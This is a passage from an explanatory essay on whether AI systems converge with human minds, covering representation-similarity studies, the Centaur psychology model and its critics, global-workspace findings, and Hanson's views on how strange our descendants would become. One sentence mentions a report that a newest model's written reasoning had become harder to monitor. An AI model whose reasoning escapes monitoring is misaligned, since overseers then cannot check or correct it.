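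They tested this by giving about a thousand photographs to vision models and the captions to language models. For each photograph, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many items the two lists shared. The lists overlapped more when the language model was better, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images. Huh and colleagues suggested that few representations work well for many tasks, so as a network learns more tasks, fewer representations suit all of them. This resembles Minsky's argument, but with evidence from real systems.

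The agreement was far from complete. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning the lists shared between one and two items out of ten. Chance alone would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was mostly noise or a sign that the models represented the world quite differently.

Later work has given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate representations from one language model into those of another without any matching examples. It worked well between several models with different designs, which would be unlikely if their representations had no common structure. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still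 tended to place the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

All this compares machines with each other. Marcel Binz and colleagues made a more direct comparison with people in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They built a model called Centaur by training a Meta language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, which included gambling, memory and trial-and-error learning tasks. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological theories in nearly every experiment, and it also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

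Critics of Centaur doubt that it reaches its answers as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always answer with one particular letter. Centaur often continued to predict the original participants' choices, as if it had learned patterns in the answers without understanding the task. Centaur still succeeds at prediction, but these results show that a system can match human choices over a wide range and behave quite unlike a person just outside it.

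AI systems may also resemble humans in how their minds are organised. According to a well-known theory in psychology, the brain has a *global workspace*, a shared space of limited capacity that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like representations in AI. If other researchers confirm the result, it will show a similarity in how AI and humans think, but not that the systems share human values or have experiences. Nor would it necessarily show that AI inherited this structure from humans, since any system with many specialised parts may benefit from a shared workspace.

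However, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

None of this is strong evidence about distant successors. Today's systems have learned from records that people made, and most come from a few companies that use similar methods and copy each other's successes. The systems may agree because of these shared origins, without having discovered anything about reality. A proper test of convergence would need a capable mind that had learned about the world without human text, photographs or teachers, and no such mind exists. Researchers also choose the tests, which mostly concern things that people can see, describe or choose between. A system might resemble us on all of them and differ greatly on matters that people never think about.

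The distance in time is an even bigger problem. Centaur appeared within a few years of the first widely used language models, but Rees's successors may live billions of years later. Someone who saw only the first cells with a nucleus could not have inferred much about whales. For the same reason, a model that behaves strangely in 2026 is poor evidence that its remote descendants will be alien.

### How strange would our descendants become without AI?

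Hanson has argued, especially in essays since 2023, that people who fear AI often wrongly compare a future of strange machines with one in which our descendants remain much like us. He thinks the second future was never likely, because biological and cultural change would eventually make our descendants strange too. In his view, people would dislike much of the same things about any distant future if they could see it clearly.

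In the 1950s the linguist Morris Swadesh estimated that a language keeps about 86 of its 100 most basic words over a thousand years. At that rate, 22 would remain after ten thousand years and only one after thirty thousand. Linguists no longer believe that the rate is constant, but an English speaker today still needs a translation to read *Beowulf*, a poem about a thousand years old. Values change too. Three centuries ago, most societies accepted some form of slavery, and now no government openly defends it. We don't usually regret this change, though a slave trader of 1700 would find it baffling.

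Hanson's argument is strongest over very long periods. A lineage living on different planets for a million years would probably split into several species even if nobody built a thinking machine. Genetic engineering could make this split happen much sooner.

The argument is weaker over a few centuries, because culture changes faster than the human body and mind. Readers of *Beowulf* in translation still understand why a mother wants revenge for her son. Babies still need years of care, and adults still feel hunger and grief. A machine need not have any of these needs or feelings, so it could differ from us on its first day in ways that ordinary descendants might not for a very long time. Hanson can reply that AI systems are also our descendants, because they grow out of our culture. This is a good reason to expect some inheritance at first, but a culture without human bodies would lack one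 of the main things that have kept human cultures alike.

Measuring how much of the difference is due to AI requires comparing futures with and without it at the same date. In 2100, descendants without AI would very probably still be recognisably human, so almost any radical difference by then would come from technology of the kind Vinge had in mind. In a million years, our successors might be unrecognisable in both futures, in which case AI would mainly have made the change happen sooner. If values had been locked in early, the machines of that time might even have more in common with us than our biological descendants would have had without AI.
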